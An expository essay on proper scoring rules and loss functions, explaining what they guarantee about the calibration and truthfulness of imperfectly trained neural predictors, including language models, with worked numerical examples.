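# What proper scoring rules guarantee for limited, imperfectly trained neural predictors

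## The guarantee and the conditions it depends on

A scoring rule is a formula that grades a probability forecast against what happens. For example, it takes a forecast of a 70 percent chance of rain and whether it rained, and returns one number. According to Waghmare and Ziegel's *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (2025), such rules began in meteorology as summaries of forecasting performance, and economists later used them to elicit people's beliefs. In 1950 the meteorological statistician Glenn Brier looked for a rule that a dishonest forecaster could not game. In 1956 John McCarthy stated the general property such a rule needs, which is that no forecast has a better expected grade than the true probability. Rules with this property are called proper. Machine learning researchers use the same formulas to train neural networks and call them loss functions, or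 losses.

Networks that output probabilities are usually trained on a proper loss. A theorem guarantees that a predictor outputs the true probabilities if it is chosen from all possible functions and exactly minimizes such a loss, averaged over the whole distribution of cases. No network in practical use meets these conditions.

### Proper and strictly proper losses

Take one event that either happens (y = 1) or does not (y = 0), and let p be its true probability. The predictor outputs a number q between 0 and 1, its report. A loss ℓ(q, y) assigns a penalty to each pair of report and outcome, so the expected loss of reporting q is

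p·ℓ(q, 1) + (1 − p)·ℓ(q, 0).

The loss is proper if, for every p, reporting q = p minimizes the expected loss. It is strictly proper if q = p is always the only report that does.

The guarantee depends mostly on the rule being strictly proper, which means that the true probability is the only report with the lowest expected loss. Suppose someone rounds each report to yes or no at one half and counts the mistakes. For an event with p = 0.7, the reports 0.51, 0.7 and 0.99 all round to yes and have an expected loss of 0.3. This loss is proper, since 0.7 is among the best reports, but it does not favor 0.7 over 0.99. Other natural choices are not proper at all. With the absolute difference |q − y| and p = 0.7, the expected loss is 0.7 − 0.4q, which falls as q rises, so the best report is 1. Its expected loss is 0.30, while reporting the true probability has an expected loss of 0.42.

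Two strictly proper losses matter most here. The squared loss, or Brier score, is (q − y)². The log loss is minus the logarithm of the probability that the predictor gave to whatever happened; machine learning knows it as cross-entropy. (Some authors flip the sign and speak of a reward to maximize, among them Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*. Lower is better throughout what follows.)

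For the squared loss the proof takes one line:

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p − 2pq + q² = p(1 − p) + (q − p)².

The term p(1 − p) does not contain q, so no report can change it. The term (q − p)² is zero when q = p and positive otherwise. With p = 0.7 and a report of q = 0.9, the expected loss is 0.21 + 0.04 = 0.25, and reporting 0.7 instead would remove only the 0.04.

Every proper loss splits in this way:

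expected loss = entropy + divergence.

The entropy is the expected loss of reporting p itself, which measures how unpredictable the outcome is under that loss. The divergence is the extra expected loss from reporting q instead. It is never negative, and for a strictly proper loss it is zero only when q = p. For the log loss, the entropy is Shannon entropy and the divergence is Kullback–Leibler divergence. In the example above they are about 0.611 and 0.154 (with natural logarithms). The same split holds for more than two outcomes, where p and q stand for whole distributions.

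Graphing the entropy against p shows why the split is so general. The graph is an arch, which for the squared loss is p(1 − p). The height at p of the tangent drawn at q is exactly the expected loss of reporting q when the truth is p. A tangent to an arch never goes below it, so the expected loss is never less than the entropy, and the vertical distance between the tangent and the arch at p is the divergence. Gneiting and Raftery proved that every proper loss, apart from some irregular ones with infinite values, comes from a concave entropy curve in this way, and that a strictly concave curve gives a strictly proper loss.

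### From one event to a function of inputs

A network does not report on a single event. It receives an input x, such as an image or a stretch of text, and returns a report f(x). The target is the true conditional probability p(x), the probability of the outcome given that input under the distribution that generates the data. The expected loss over that whole distribution is the population loss, and it is an average over inputs:

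population loss of f = average over x of [expected loss of reporting f(x) when the truth is p(x)].

Each term in the average depends on f only through f(x). If f can be any function, we can choose f(x) separately for each input, and the best choice is always f(x) = p(x). So the function that minimizes the whole average is p(x). Waghmare and Ziegel state that a loss is strictly proper if and only if, for every joint distribution of inputs and outcomes, the population loss is lowest exactly when f(x) equals the true conditional distribution, except perhaps on a set of inputs with total probability zero.

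The excess loss of a predictor is its population loss minus that of reporting p(x) everywhere. By the split above, this equals the average divergence between p(x) and f(x), which for the squared loss is the average of (f(x) − p(x))². Excess loss is therefore the relevant quantity for truthfulness, but it can't be read directly from a test score. A log loss of 0.61 might come from a perfect predictor of events that happen 70 percent of the time, or from a poor predictor of events whose p(x) is close to 0 or 1. Distinguishing these cases requires the entropy, which nobody knows exactly for real data.

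### What the argument used

The derivation is short enough that one can read its conditions off it.

1. **Every function is available.** The argument set f(x) separately for each input. A network cannot do that, because its inputs share weights: a change that corrects the report on one input moves the reports on others.

2. **The optimizer finds the exact global minimum.** Strict propriety identifies the lowest point and does not, by itself, describe the points near it. Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues (2023), in *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?*, describe the usual situation: a model of bounded capacity, and an algorithm such as stochastic gradient descent that one can only expect to reach approximate local minima.

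3. **The loss is the population loss.** Training uses the training loss, the average over a finite set of examples.

4. **The input has positive probability.** Changing the report on an input that never arises leaves the population loss as it was, so the minimum places no constraint there. (Where inputs vary continuously and any single one has probability zero, the condition applies to sets of inputs.)

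5. **The report does not affect the outcome.** The proof held p fixed while q varied.

The choice of strictly proper loss matters when the trained predictor falls short of p(x). All strictly proper losses are minimized by the same predictor, but as Waghmare and Ziegel point out, they can rank imperfect predictors differently even with infinite data. Suppose an event has p = 0.01, and one predictor reports 0.0001 while another reports 0.05. Under squared loss, the report of 0.0001 is better, with an excess expected loss of about 0.0001 against 0.0016. Under log loss, the report of 0.05 is better, with an excess of about 0.025 against 0.036, because log loss heavily penalizes near-certainty on the rare occasions when the event happens.

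The requirements that every function be available and that training minimize the population loss also conflict in practice. Suppose that every function is available, each input appears once in the training set, and the optimizer succeeds completely. The function that minimizes a strictly proper loss on the training set then outputs 1 for every example where the event happened and 0 for every example where it did not, even for an input with p(x) = 0.7. More data helps, as does training in a single pass over a very large dataset, so that each example is used only once. Błasiok and colleagues cite the one-pass training of many large language models as a case where it is reasonable to treat the loss as the population loss.

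McCarthy's 1956 paper states the assumption that reports do not affect outcomes, as Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025) note in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*. Without this assumption the guarantee fails. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) proves that for every strictly proper loss there are cases where the report changes the outcome's probability and the best-scoring report does not match the resulting probability, even though exactly one accurate report exists. In their simulations with the squared loss, the best-scoring reports were often off by more than 5 to 10 percent. Sometimes no accurate report exists. Boeken and colleagues give the example of a stylized epidemic in which any forecast above one half triggers social distancing and prevents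 the outbreak, while any lower forecast lets it happen. Everything below assumes that reports do not affect outcomes.

### Two meanings of "truthful"

A report can be truthful because it matches what the forecaster believes, or because it matches how often the event happens. The inequality behind proper losses is the same in both cases, but p is the forecaster's belief in the first and the event's frequency in the second. Gneiting and Raftery discuss both uses of a strictly proper rule, which encourages a forecaster to report her true belief and also gives a way to fit a statistical model to data.

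The classic treatment of belief is the statistician Leonard Savage's 1971 paper on eliciting personal probabilities. Sono (2006) quotes its last section at length in *個人的確率の抽出に関する1971年のサヴェジ氏の論文の第10節について*. Savage had in mind a weatherman, a doctor, a lawyer, or a geologist asked about oil at the bottom of a deep hole. This person already has an opinion, knows the scoring rule, and chooses what to say. The expected loss in the theorem is the one the forecaster calculates, so p is the forecaster's own probability. A geologist who assigns a probability of 0.2 to striking oil in wells that strike it 70 percent of the time minimizes her own expected loss by reporting 0.2, so the rule secures an honest report but not an accurate one.

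Even honesty depended on facts about the person, and Savage worried about several of them. If the sums at stake are large, the expert may shade the report, because the value of money to her is not proportional to the amount. If the decision to drill depends on her advice, a pessimistic report may mean that nobody ever drills, and then there is no outcome to score. (Training data can have the same hole. A lender that records repayment only for the people it lent to has no outcomes for those it turned away, so a network trained on its records learns a repayment rate among approved borrowers.)

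In training, an algorithm adjusts the parameters to reduce the loss on examples, and nobody chooses a report. The probability p in the theorem is the frequency in the distribution that supplies those examples, so the theorem does not refer to beliefs. If all the conditions held, it would guarantee that the network's reports equal p(x), which is a strong kind of accuracy. It would not show whether the network contains a belief, meaning an internal state, distinct from the report, that represents how likely something is. Oesterheld and colleagues need such beliefs to call an AI's reports honest, and they say in a footnote that they assume them.

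Savage saw that an expert can have good information and still give bad reports. In a passage that Sono quotes, he imagines an expert who always gives a very small probability to what actually occurs and to nothing else. This expert would be as useful as an omniscient one, since the event given the very small probability is always the one that occurs, yet nobody should adopt the reports as their own opinion. A proper loss would score this expert terribly because it scores the reported probabilities, regardless of what the expert knows.

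Under the frequency reading, a language model minimizes its expected loss by reporting how often a piece of text comes next, whether or not the resulting statement is true. The cross-entropy loss used in training is the log loss, the input x is the text so far, and the outcome is the next piece of text, so p(x) is the probability that a given piece comes next. Suppose that of all the passages in the training distribution that begin "A penny dropped from the Empire State Building would", 60 percent continue with "kill". The report with the lowest expected loss gives "kill" a probability of 0.6. A report of 0.01 might reflect the physics better, but it would have a higher expected loss. If the same words come at the end of a physics exam, the frequency may well be different, and the best report changes with it even though the facts about pennies are the same.

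The target p(x) depends on what the loss counts as the outcome. If a network is trained to predict whether people label statements true or false, p(x) is the probability that a labeler marks statement x as true. If nine in ten labelers accept a common misconception, the correct report for it is 0.9. A reader who learns that a network was trained with a proper loss therefore needs to know what the loss counted as the outcome before asking how well the training went.

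### Where the excess loss comes from

Once the outcome is settled, the shortfall of a real network has three sources. Bottou and Bousquet, in *The Tradeoffs of Large Scale Learning*, separate them by placing two intermediate predictors between the ideal p(x) and the predictor that training returns. One makes the best feasible reports: among all the functions that the model class can produce, it has the lowest population loss. The other, from the same class, has the lowest training loss. Then

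excess loss = approximation gap + estimation gap + optimization gap.

The approximation gap is the population loss of the best feasible predictor minus that of p(x), and it arises because the model class is limited. The estimation gap is the further increase in population loss from minimizing the training loss rather than the population loss, and it arises because the data are finite. The optimization gap is the change in population loss from stopping before the training loss reaches its minimum.

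For example, suppose two inputs are equally common, with p(x) = 0.2 for one and 0.8 for the other, and the model class contains only constants, so the predictor must report the same value c for both. Under the squared loss, its excess loss is 0.09 + (c − 0.5)². The best feasible report is 0.5, which leaves an approximation gap of 0.09. This report is calibrated, meaning that the event happens half the time among inputs that receive it, but it is wrong by 0.3 on each input. Now suppose that by chance the event happens in 60 percent of the training examples. The training loss is then lowest at c = 0.6, which adds an estimation gap of 0.01. If the optimizer stops at 0.65, it adds an optimization gap of 0.0125, for a total excess loss of 0.1125.

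If the optimizer approaches the training minimum from the other side and stops at 0.55, the optimization gap is −0.0075. Stopping early helped because the expected loss is lower at 0.55 than at the training minimum. Bottou and Bousquet define the gaps as averages over possible training sets, which smooths out such luck, but the example shows that a lower training loss does not guarantee better reports.

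Reducing one of the three gaps can widen another. A larger model class shrinks the approximation gap but tends to widen the estimation gap. More examples shrink the estimation gap but take computing time that could have gone into finer optimization. When data is the limit, one can optimize as precisely as one likes, leaving only the approximation and estimation gaps in the excess loss. When computing time is the limit, Bottou and Bousquet find that it can be better to optimize loosely and use the time to process more examples. In their analysis, stochastic gradient descent is among the worst methods for minimizing the training loss but among the best for reaching a low population loss in a given time. This gives practitioners with fixed computing time good reason not to aim for the exact minimum that the theorem requires.

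The decomposition holds for any predictor, since it only adds and subtracts the same quantities. The rates that Bottou and Bousquet derive, however, assume models that are linear in their parameters, and their comparison of algorithms also assumes a training loss with a single minimum. Their simplest bound on the estimation gap grows with the square root of the ratio of parameters to examples, so it is of little use for a model with more parameters than examples. We also don't know how close a deep network's training loss comes to its global minimum. The three gaps are still well defined for such a network, but we can't infer their sizes from the fact that the loss was proper.

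## Converting a gap in loss into a bound on false reports

Under the squared loss, a network's excess loss limits how far its reports f(x) can be, on average, from the true probabilities p(x), because the excess loss is the average of (f(x) − p(x))². If the excess loss is 0.0004, the average size of the error is at most √0.0004 = 0.02.

For the log loss the excess is the average Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between p(x) and f(x), which is not in units of probability. A standard result, Pinsker's inequality, converts it:

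total variation distance between p and q ≤ √(KL divergence / 2).

The total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that p and q give to any set of outcomes. For a single yes-or-no event it is just |q − p|. The inequality holds at each input, and the average of a square root is never more than the square root of the average, so

mean total variation distance ≤ √(excess log loss / 2).

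An excess of 0.02 nats (a nat is the unit of log loss with natural logarithms) therefore means that the reports are off by at most 0.1 on average. The error can come very close to this bound. If an event has probability 0.5 and the network reports 0.6, the excess is 0.0204 nats, the bound is 0.101 and the error is 0.1. The bound is looser for events that are nearly certain or nearly impossible. If the probability is 0.01 and the network reports 0.05, the excess is 0.025 nats and the bound is 0.11, but the error is only 0.04.

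### Which losses give such a bound

The general condition comes from Agarwal (2012), in *Surrogate Regret Bounds for Bipartite Ranking via Strongly Proper Losses*, which concerns predictors that rank cases, for example by how likely each patient is to have a disease. Agarwal wanted to show that a small excess loss implies a good ranking, and needed a bound on the error of the reports along the way. A loss for yes-or-no events is λ-strongly proper, for some λ greater than 0, if for every p and q

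expected loss of reporting q − expected loss of reporting p ≥ (λ/2)·(q − p)².

Averaging over inputs as before gives a mean error of at most √(2 × excess / λ). The log loss has λ = 4, which gives the √(excess/2) above, and the squared loss has λ = 2, which gives √excess. Multiplying any loss by ten multiplies both λ and the excess by ten and leaves the bound unchanged, so a larger λ does not make a loss better.

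Agarwal proved that a proper loss (again leaving aside some irregular ones with infinite values) is λ-strongly proper exactly when its entropy curve, the arch described earlier, bends downward at a rate of at least λ everywhere. For the log loss, this rate is 1/(p(1 − p)), which has a minimum of 4 at p = 0.5. The rate grows without limit as p approaches 0 or 1, which is why the bound is loose there.

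Strict propriety alone does not guarantee a bound of this form. For example, a loss whose entropy curve is a constant minus (p − 0.5)⁴ is strictly proper because the curve is strictly concave, but the curve is almost flat around one half. When p = 0.5, a report of 0.6 has an excess loss of 0.0003, compared with 0.01 under the squared loss. The excess grows with the fourth power of the report's distance from p = 0.5, so a small excess is much weaker evidence of an accurate report than it would be under the squared loss.

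In *Proper losses regret at least 1/2-order*, Bao and Takatsu (2024) extended the analysis to any finite number of outcomes. They showed that strict propriety is necessary and sufficient for a bound on the error that shrinks to zero along with the excess loss. They also showed that, for a broad class of strictly proper losses, no such bound shrinks faster than the square root of the excess. The square root arises because a smooth curve separates from its tangent slowly at first, so an error of 0.01 adds only 0.0001 to the squared loss. With a square-root bound, halving the guaranteed error requires cutting the excess to a quarter.

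A bound on the total variation distance also limits the harm from acting on the reports. If a user always picks the outcome that the network reports as most likely, their chance of being right is lower than if they picked the outcome that is truly most likely by at most twice that distance. At an excess loss of 0.02 nats, the average drop is at most 20 percentage points, which is a weak guarantee for an excess that looks small.

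### Rare inputs

A small average error still allows large errors on some inputs. In the earlier example, the excess squared loss was 0.0004, so at most 4 percent of inputs can have errors above 0.1. If more than 4 percent did, those inputs alone would contribute more than 0.04 × 0.01 = 0.0004 to the average.

Suppose a class of inputs makes up one case in ten thousand, and the event always happens for these inputs but the network always reports 0. The squared error on each of them is 1, the maximum, but the class adds only 0.0001 to the excess loss. An excess of 0.0004 could come from four such classes.

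If a class has frequency w, the average excess within the class is at most the total excess divided by w. For the squared loss, this bound is informative only if w is larger than the total excess, because the squared error can't exceed 1.

The same division applies to the log loss, despite its heavy penalty for confident errors. With a total excess of 0.02 nats and w = 0.0001, the average excess within the class can be as high as 200 nats. A network could assign a probability of e⁻²⁰⁰, roughly 1 in 10⁸⁷, to an event that is certain to happen, on every input in the class, and stay within this limit. Real networks are unlikely to be that extreme, but a small average excess does not rule it out. This matters most when the rare inputs are safety-critical.

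The frequency w is measured in the distribution that defines the loss. If a class is a thousand times more common among a network's users than in the test data, it contributes a thousand times more to the average error, even if every p(x) stays the same. A network with a guaranteed mean squared error of at most 0.0004 on the test distribution could have an error of 0.1 among its users if the class goes from one case in ten thousand to one in ten.

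### Accumulation over long texts

A language model reports a distribution for the next token, a word or fragment of a word. Multiplying these reports along a text gives the probability that the model assigns to the whole text, so one can also ask how close the model is to the true distribution over whole texts. KL divergence adds up along the way:

KL divergence over whole texts = sum over positions of the mean KL divergence at that position,

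where the mean is over the preceding text as it occurs in the real data. At 0.02 nats per token, a text of 500 tokens accumulates 10 nats.

Pinsker's inequality then limits the total variation distance to √5, or about 2.24, which gives no information because that distance can never exceed 1. The bound reaches 1 at a total of 2 nats, which a model with this excess accumulates after 100 tokens. The Bretagnolle–Huber inequality, which is sharper for large divergences, puts the distance below 0.99998, barely under the maximum. A feature found in every real 500-token text could appear in only one of every 22,000 texts sampled from the model without contradicting the measured excess, since e¹⁰ is about 22,000.

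Weak inequalities don't fully explain this, because small errors in each report can add up to a large difference between whole sequences. Suppose the text is replaced with 500 flips of a fair coin, and the network reports a 0.6 probability of heads each time. Its excess is about 0.02 nats per flip, and each report is off by only 0.1. Real sequences have about 250 heads, with a standard deviation of about 11, while sequences sampled from the network have about 300. Guessing "network" whenever there are at least 275 heads is wrong less than 2 percent of the time for either kind of sequence. The total variation distance between the two distributions over sequences is above 0.97.

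The same average excess of 10 nats could also come from a much better predictor, one whose reports are exactly right on 98 percent of texts and whose excess is 500 nats on each of the others. The average does not distinguish these cases, so an excess of 0.02 nats per token can support a claim about individual next-token reports without supporting one about whole answers, plans or proofs.

### The unknown entropy floor

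All these bounds start from the excess loss, but a test measures the total loss, which also includes the entropy. Language model researchers call the entropy the irreducible loss or the floor. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) points out that more parameters and data don't change it.

It is easy to find a lower bound on a model's excess loss. If a second model's loss is 0.05 nats per token lower on the same distribution, the first model's excess is at least 0.05 nats per token. Post-processing the first model's reports gives a bound in the same way if it lowers the loss, since the processed reports are a better predictor. Failing to find an improvement by either method is only weak evidence that the excess is small, because a better predictor may exist that no one has built.

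Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026), in *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, obtained such a lower bound by pooling models. One of their tests used three copies of Delphi, an open language model with 9.7 billion parameters, each trained from a different random seed. They averaged the copies' log probabilities for each token and rescaled the result into a distribution. On web text collected in August 2026, the pooled reports' loss was 0.011 nats per byte lower than the copies' average loss (a byte is about one character of English). The copies' average excess loss is therefore at least 0.011 nats per byte. This comparison does not detect errors that all three copies share, because averaging does not remove them.

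An upper bound on the excess loss requires a lower bound on the entropy. No predictor's loss can provide one, because every predictor's loss is at or above the entropy.

If each input comes with two independent outcomes, y and y′, such as two labelers' verdicts on one image, we can estimate the excess squared loss without estimating the entropy. For an input with report f and true probability p, the expected value of (f − y)(f − y′) is exactly (f − p)², so the average of this product over many inputs estimates the excess. When the true probabilities are near one half, estimating the excess to within 0.0004 takes about 1.5 million inputs with two labels each. The method doesn't work for most text, because a context of several hundred tokens occurs once and has one continuation.

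For language models, researchers instead estimate the floor by extrapolation. They train many models of different sizes on different amounts of data and fit a curve, called a scaling law, to the losses. A common form is

loss = E + A/N^α + B/D^β,

where N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and the fit chooses E, A, B, α and β. As N and D grow without limit, the last two terms vanish and the loss approaches E, which serves as the estimate of the floor.

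The best-known fit of this form is from Hoffmann and colleagues (2022), who used it to design Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters. They trained over 400 models and estimated a floor of 1.69 nats per token. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered the results of 240 of these runs from a published plot, refitted the same formula and got 1.82, with a standard error of 0.03. The estimates differed mainly because Hoffmann and colleagues had averaged the fitting errors over runs instead of summing them, which made their optimizer stop before it had converged. They later confirmed this.

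The difference of 0.12 nats per token in the floor is six times the excess of 0.02 used as an example above. For Chinchilla, which Hoffmann and colleagues trained with 70 billion parameters and 20 tokens per parameter, the excess is about 0.23 nats per token under the original formula and about 0.16 under the corrected one. By Pinsker's inequality, the mean total variation distance is then at most 0.34 or 0.28, respectively, and even the lower bound allows quite inaccurate reports.

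Even with a corrected optimizer, the floor can be estimated from the data only together with the rest of the curve. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) gives an example with six models from Pythia, a family of open language models. Assuming a floor of zero when fitting their losses changed the exponent α by nearly a factor of two. Subtracting the floor before fitting the remainder would require a very accurate value of the floor, which is usually available only from the fit itself.

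The choice of formula matters as well. Ravanbakhsh's group compared two descriptions of how the excess shrinks with model size. One uses a single power law for the whole excess, while the other uses separate power laws for the part that pooling removes and the part that remains. Both matched the measured losses about equally well, and the group says larger models will be needed to tell them apart.

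Even if the curve is right, E may not be the entropy. E is the loss that this kind of model approaches as it grows. If every model in the fit has a limitation that size doesn't remove, E includes the extra loss this causes, and the excess computed from E is too small. One such limitation is a limited context. *Large language models and the entropy of English* (2025) found that in many kinds of English text, the loss per character keeps falling as the model sees more of the preceding text, out to at least 10,000 characters. A model that sees 1,000 characters could therefore match the true conditional probabilities given those characters and still have a higher loss than a model that sees 10,000. For this reason, anyone who quotes an excess should say how much preceding text counts as the input.

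The newest estimates disagree too. On the web text from August 2026, Ravanbakhsh and colleagues put the floor at 0.317 nats per byte, with a range from 0.260 to 0.334, and they call this uncertainty the most important limitation of their results. *Scaling limit of the Random Language Model* (2026) extrapolated over context length instead of model size. On C4, another collection of cleaned web text, its limits for four models ran from 0.71 to 0.84 bits per character, or about 0.49 to 0.58 nats. These are between one and a half and two times the central figure from Ravanbakhsh's group, probably in part because each limit describes one fixed model with unlimited context and so includes that model's own excess loss. The limits also vary with the kind of text. For OLMo, one of the models, the limit was 0.69 bits per character on Wikipedia and 1.20 on poetry.

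The 9.7-billion-parameter Delphi model shows most clearly how this uncertainty affects a bound. Its average loss on the recent web text was 0.446 nats per byte. Depending on where in the range the floor lies, the excess is between 0.11 and 0.19 nats per byte, or 10 to 17 times the lower bound from pooling. One Delphi token covers about 4.9 bytes of this text, so the excess is roughly 0.55 to 0.92 nats per token, and the upper bound on the mean total variation distance is between 0.53 and 0.68. The actual distance may be far smaller, but the excess for this model and this text is too large to show that the reports are accurate.

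### Moving a report toward the truth

The floor cancels when one compares two predictors on the same distribution, so the difference between their population losses equals the difference between their excess losses. A test set can estimate this difference. Does a falling loss then at least show that the reports are becoming more truthful?

One direction holds for every proper loss. If a report moves in a straight line toward the true probabilities, without passing them, its expected loss never rises. The proof uses only the definition of a proper loss. Write L(p, q) for the expected loss of reporting q when the truth is p, and let the new report be

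r = (1 − t)q + tp, with t between 0 and 1,

so that r lies on the line from the old report q to the truth p. An expected loss is an average over outcomes, weighted by their true probabilities. If the truth were r, the expected loss of any report s would therefore be the same mixture of two expected losses:

L(r, s) = (1 − t)·L(q, s) + t·L(p, s).

Because the loss is proper, r is at least as good a report as q when the truth is r. Writing out both sides with the mixture gives

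(1 − t)·L(q, r) + t·L(p, r) ≤ (1 − t)·L(q, q) + t·L(p, q).

When the truth is q, reporting q is at least as good as reporting r, so L(q, r) ≥ L(q, q). The first term on the left is therefore at least as large as the first term on the right, and the inequality can hold only if L(p, r) ≤ L(p, q). If the loss is strictly proper and q differs from p, every step from q toward the truth, p, lowers the expected loss.

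Friedman (1983), in *Effective Scoring Rules for Probabilistic Forecasts*, called a rule effective if there is some measure of distance between distributions under which a report closer to the truth always has a better expected score. The squared loss and the spherical rule, both strictly proper, have this property. Nau (1985), in *Should Scoring Rules be "Effective"?*, replied that effectiveness adds nothing to strict propriety in ensuring steady improvement toward the truth. It adds only a consistency requirement on comparisons between distributions (transitivity), which Nau found hard to justify. The log loss violates this requirement, so it is not effective under any measure of distance.

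A lower log loss therefore does not always indicate a smaller error, even on a single input. In the earlier example with p = 0.01, the report of 0.05 had a lower expected log loss than the report of 0.0001, although it is about four times as far from the truth. This does not contradict the proof, because the two reports lie on opposite sides of p, so neither lies between the other and p.

With more than two outcomes, the squared loss can improve while the report on one particular outcome gets worse. Suppose the true probabilities of three outcomes are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Replacing the report (0.5, 0.5, 0) with (0.4, 0.35, 0.25) cuts the total squared error from 0.08 to 0.015, but the reported probability of the first outcome, which was exactly right, is now off by 0.1.

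Averaging over inputs produces larger reversals. Suppose 99 percent of inputs are common and 1 percent are rare. The old predictor is off by 0.1 on every common input and exactly right on every rare one, so its excess squared loss is 0.0099. The new predictor is off by 0.05 on the common inputs and by 0.5 on the rare ones, so its excess loss is about 0.0050. The excess loss has roughly halved, and the √excess bound on the mean error has fallen from about 0.10 to 0.07, even though the error on rare inputs has risen from 0 to 0.5.

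To compare the two predictors on a particular kind of input, we should therefore use their losses on those inputs alone, not their overall losses. The floor cancels there as well. In this example, the new predictor's loss would be 0.25 higher on the rare inputs. Measuring this difference requires enough outcomes from the class, and a random test set of 10,000 cases would contain only about one from a class with a frequency of 0.0001.

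## What a network reports when it cannot represent the truth

When no function in the model class equals p(x), even perfect training can only reach the best feasible report. In the earlier example with true probabilities of 0.2 and 0.8, the class contained only constants, and the best feasible report was 0.5, which was coarse but calibrated. For some other classes, the best feasible report is not calibrated and depends on which strictly proper loss is used.

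Excess loss is the average divergence between p(x) and f(x), so the best feasible predictor is the member of the class with the smallest average divergence from p(x). It is like a projection of p(x) onto the class, with divergence as the distance. Each loss has its own divergence, so two strictly proper losses can have different best feasible predictors when the class doesn't contain p(x). When the class does contain it, p(x) minimizes both losses.

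*Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Misspecified Models* (White, 1982) is the classic treatment for the log loss. Maximum likelihood means minimizing the log loss on a data set. White showed that as the data grow, the fitted model converges to a well-defined limit even if the model class does not contain the true distribution. The statistician Cosma Shalizi, reviewing White's later book on the subject, describes this limit as the best approximation to the truth as measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence. Two teams who fit the same class to separate large data sets would therefore get nearly the same reports, and both could be wrong. Agreement between retrained models is evidence that the limit is stable, but not that it is p(x).

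### Classes that merge inputs

The only reason some classes of predictors cannot represent the truth is that they merge inputs. A decision tree, for example, sorts cases into groups by a series of yes-or-no tests and gives every case in a group the same report. Each group's report can be set independently of the others.

For such a class, the best feasible report is the same under every strictly proper loss. The expected loss at an input with true probability p is p·ℓ(q, 1) + (1 − p)·ℓ(q, 0). Averaging this over a group of inputs that all receive the report q gives the same formula, with p replaced by the group's average probability. A strictly proper loss is therefore lowest when q equals that average. If a group contains two equally common inputs with true probabilities of 0.1 and 0.6, the best report is 0.35. It is off by 0.25 on each input, but the event happens 35 percent of the time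 in the group, so the report is calibrated.

In *Loss Functions for Binary Class Probability Estimation and Classification*, Buja, Stuetzle and Shen (2005) fitted trees of this kind to data on diabetes. Whatever the loss, each tree reports for a group the proportion of its members who had diabetes. One tree, for example, reports 0.86 for everyone whose plasma glucose was above 166. The loss did affect which groups the trees formed. A loss that emphasizes high probabilities split off the high-glucose group first, while a loss that emphasizes low probabilities began with people whose body mass index was below 23.2, of whom fewer than 2 percent had diabetes.

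Under any proper loss, splitting a group into smaller ones never raises the lowest achievable loss, because each smaller group can keep the old report. *Evaluating time-to-event forecasts under fixed-horizon right-censoring* (2026) tests a consequence of this in a simulation with three forecasters, who each report the correct probabilities given what they know. The second knows everything the first does and more, and the third knows more again. Both strictly proper rules in the test ranked the three in order of knowledge. An improper rule gave its best score to a fourth, pessimistic forecaster, who had as much information as the best of the three but misused it.

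A language model with a limited context also merges inputs, because it must give the same report for all texts that are identical within that context. A longer context removes this limit if the network can use the additional text.

### Classes that tie reports together

A neural network uses the same weights for every input, so its reports for different inputs are linked. In a toy example, inputs A and B are equally common, with true probabilities of 0.1 and 0.6. The model class has a single adjustable number q and must report q² for A and q for B.

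Under the squared loss, we minimize (q² − 0.1)² + (q − 0.6)². Setting the derivative to zero gives q³ + 0.4q − 0.3 = 0, so q ≈ 0.478. Under the log loss, the same step gives 3q² + 0.4q − 0.8 = 0, so q ≈ 0.454.

| | Report for A | Report for B | Excess squared loss | Excess log loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True probabilities | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0 | 0 |
| Best under squared loss | 0.228 | 0.478 | 0.0157 | 0.0429 |
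| Best under log loss | 0.206 | 0.454 | 0.0163 | 0.0417 |

Neither predictor is calibrated. When the one fitted with the squared loss reports 0.478, the event happens 60 percent of the time. A predictor in the class could report 0.6 for B, but it would then have to report 0.36 for A, which would raise the total loss.

The two losses disagree because they weigh errors differently. Buja and colleagues describe each smooth proper loss by a weight function w, where the slope of the expected loss at a report q is (q − p)·w(q). For a small error, the divergence is about half of w(p)·(q − p)². The weight equals the rate at which the entropy curve bends downward, which set the size of the bounds in the previous section. It is constant for the squared loss and 1/(q(1 − q)) for the log loss. Under the log loss, the weight is 11.1 at a probability of 0.1 and 4.2 at 0.6. A small error on A therefore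 adds about 2.7 times as much loss as an equal error on B, so minimizing the log loss makes the error on A smaller by allowing a larger one on B.

The table also shows a ranking reversal like those described earlier: the predictor with q = 0.478 is better under the squared loss and worse under the log loss. Andrew Patton's *Comparing possibly misspecified forecasts* (2020), which Waghmare and Ziegel cite, covers such reversals. According to *Beyond Strictly Proper Scoring Rules* (2020), saying definitively which of two imperfect forecasting systems is better then requires some further measure of quality. The ranking of the three forecasters in the simulation did not reverse because each was correct given what they knew, and their knowledge was nested.

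### Logistic regression

The toy class contains no calibrated predictor, but training can fail to find one even when the class does contain one. This can happen with logistic regression, which multiplies each input by a slope, adds a constant, and turns the resulting logit into a probability with the sigmoid function. Błasiok and colleagues note that the user guide for scikit-learn, a popular machine learning library, claimed that its logistic regression gives well-calibrated predictions by default because it directly optimizes the log loss.

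The counterexample has a single numerical input x. The event happens (y = 1) in half of the cases. x is spread evenly between −1 and 3 when the event happens, and between −3 and 1 when it does not (y = 0). The true probability p(x) therefore rises in steps: it is 0 when x is below −1, one half when x is between −1 and 1, and 1 when x is above 1. Logistic regression can only produce a smooth S-shaped curve.

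By symmetry, the best constant term is zero, so the report is the sigmoid of bx for some slope b. The population log loss is lowest when the average of x times the residual is zero, and solving this numerically gives b ≈ 1.447. At x = 0.9, the report is 0.79, but the true probability is 0.5. At x = 1.1, the report is 0.83, but the true probability is 1. Each report comes from only one value of x, so these are also calibration errors. When the report is 0.79, for example, the event happens half the time.

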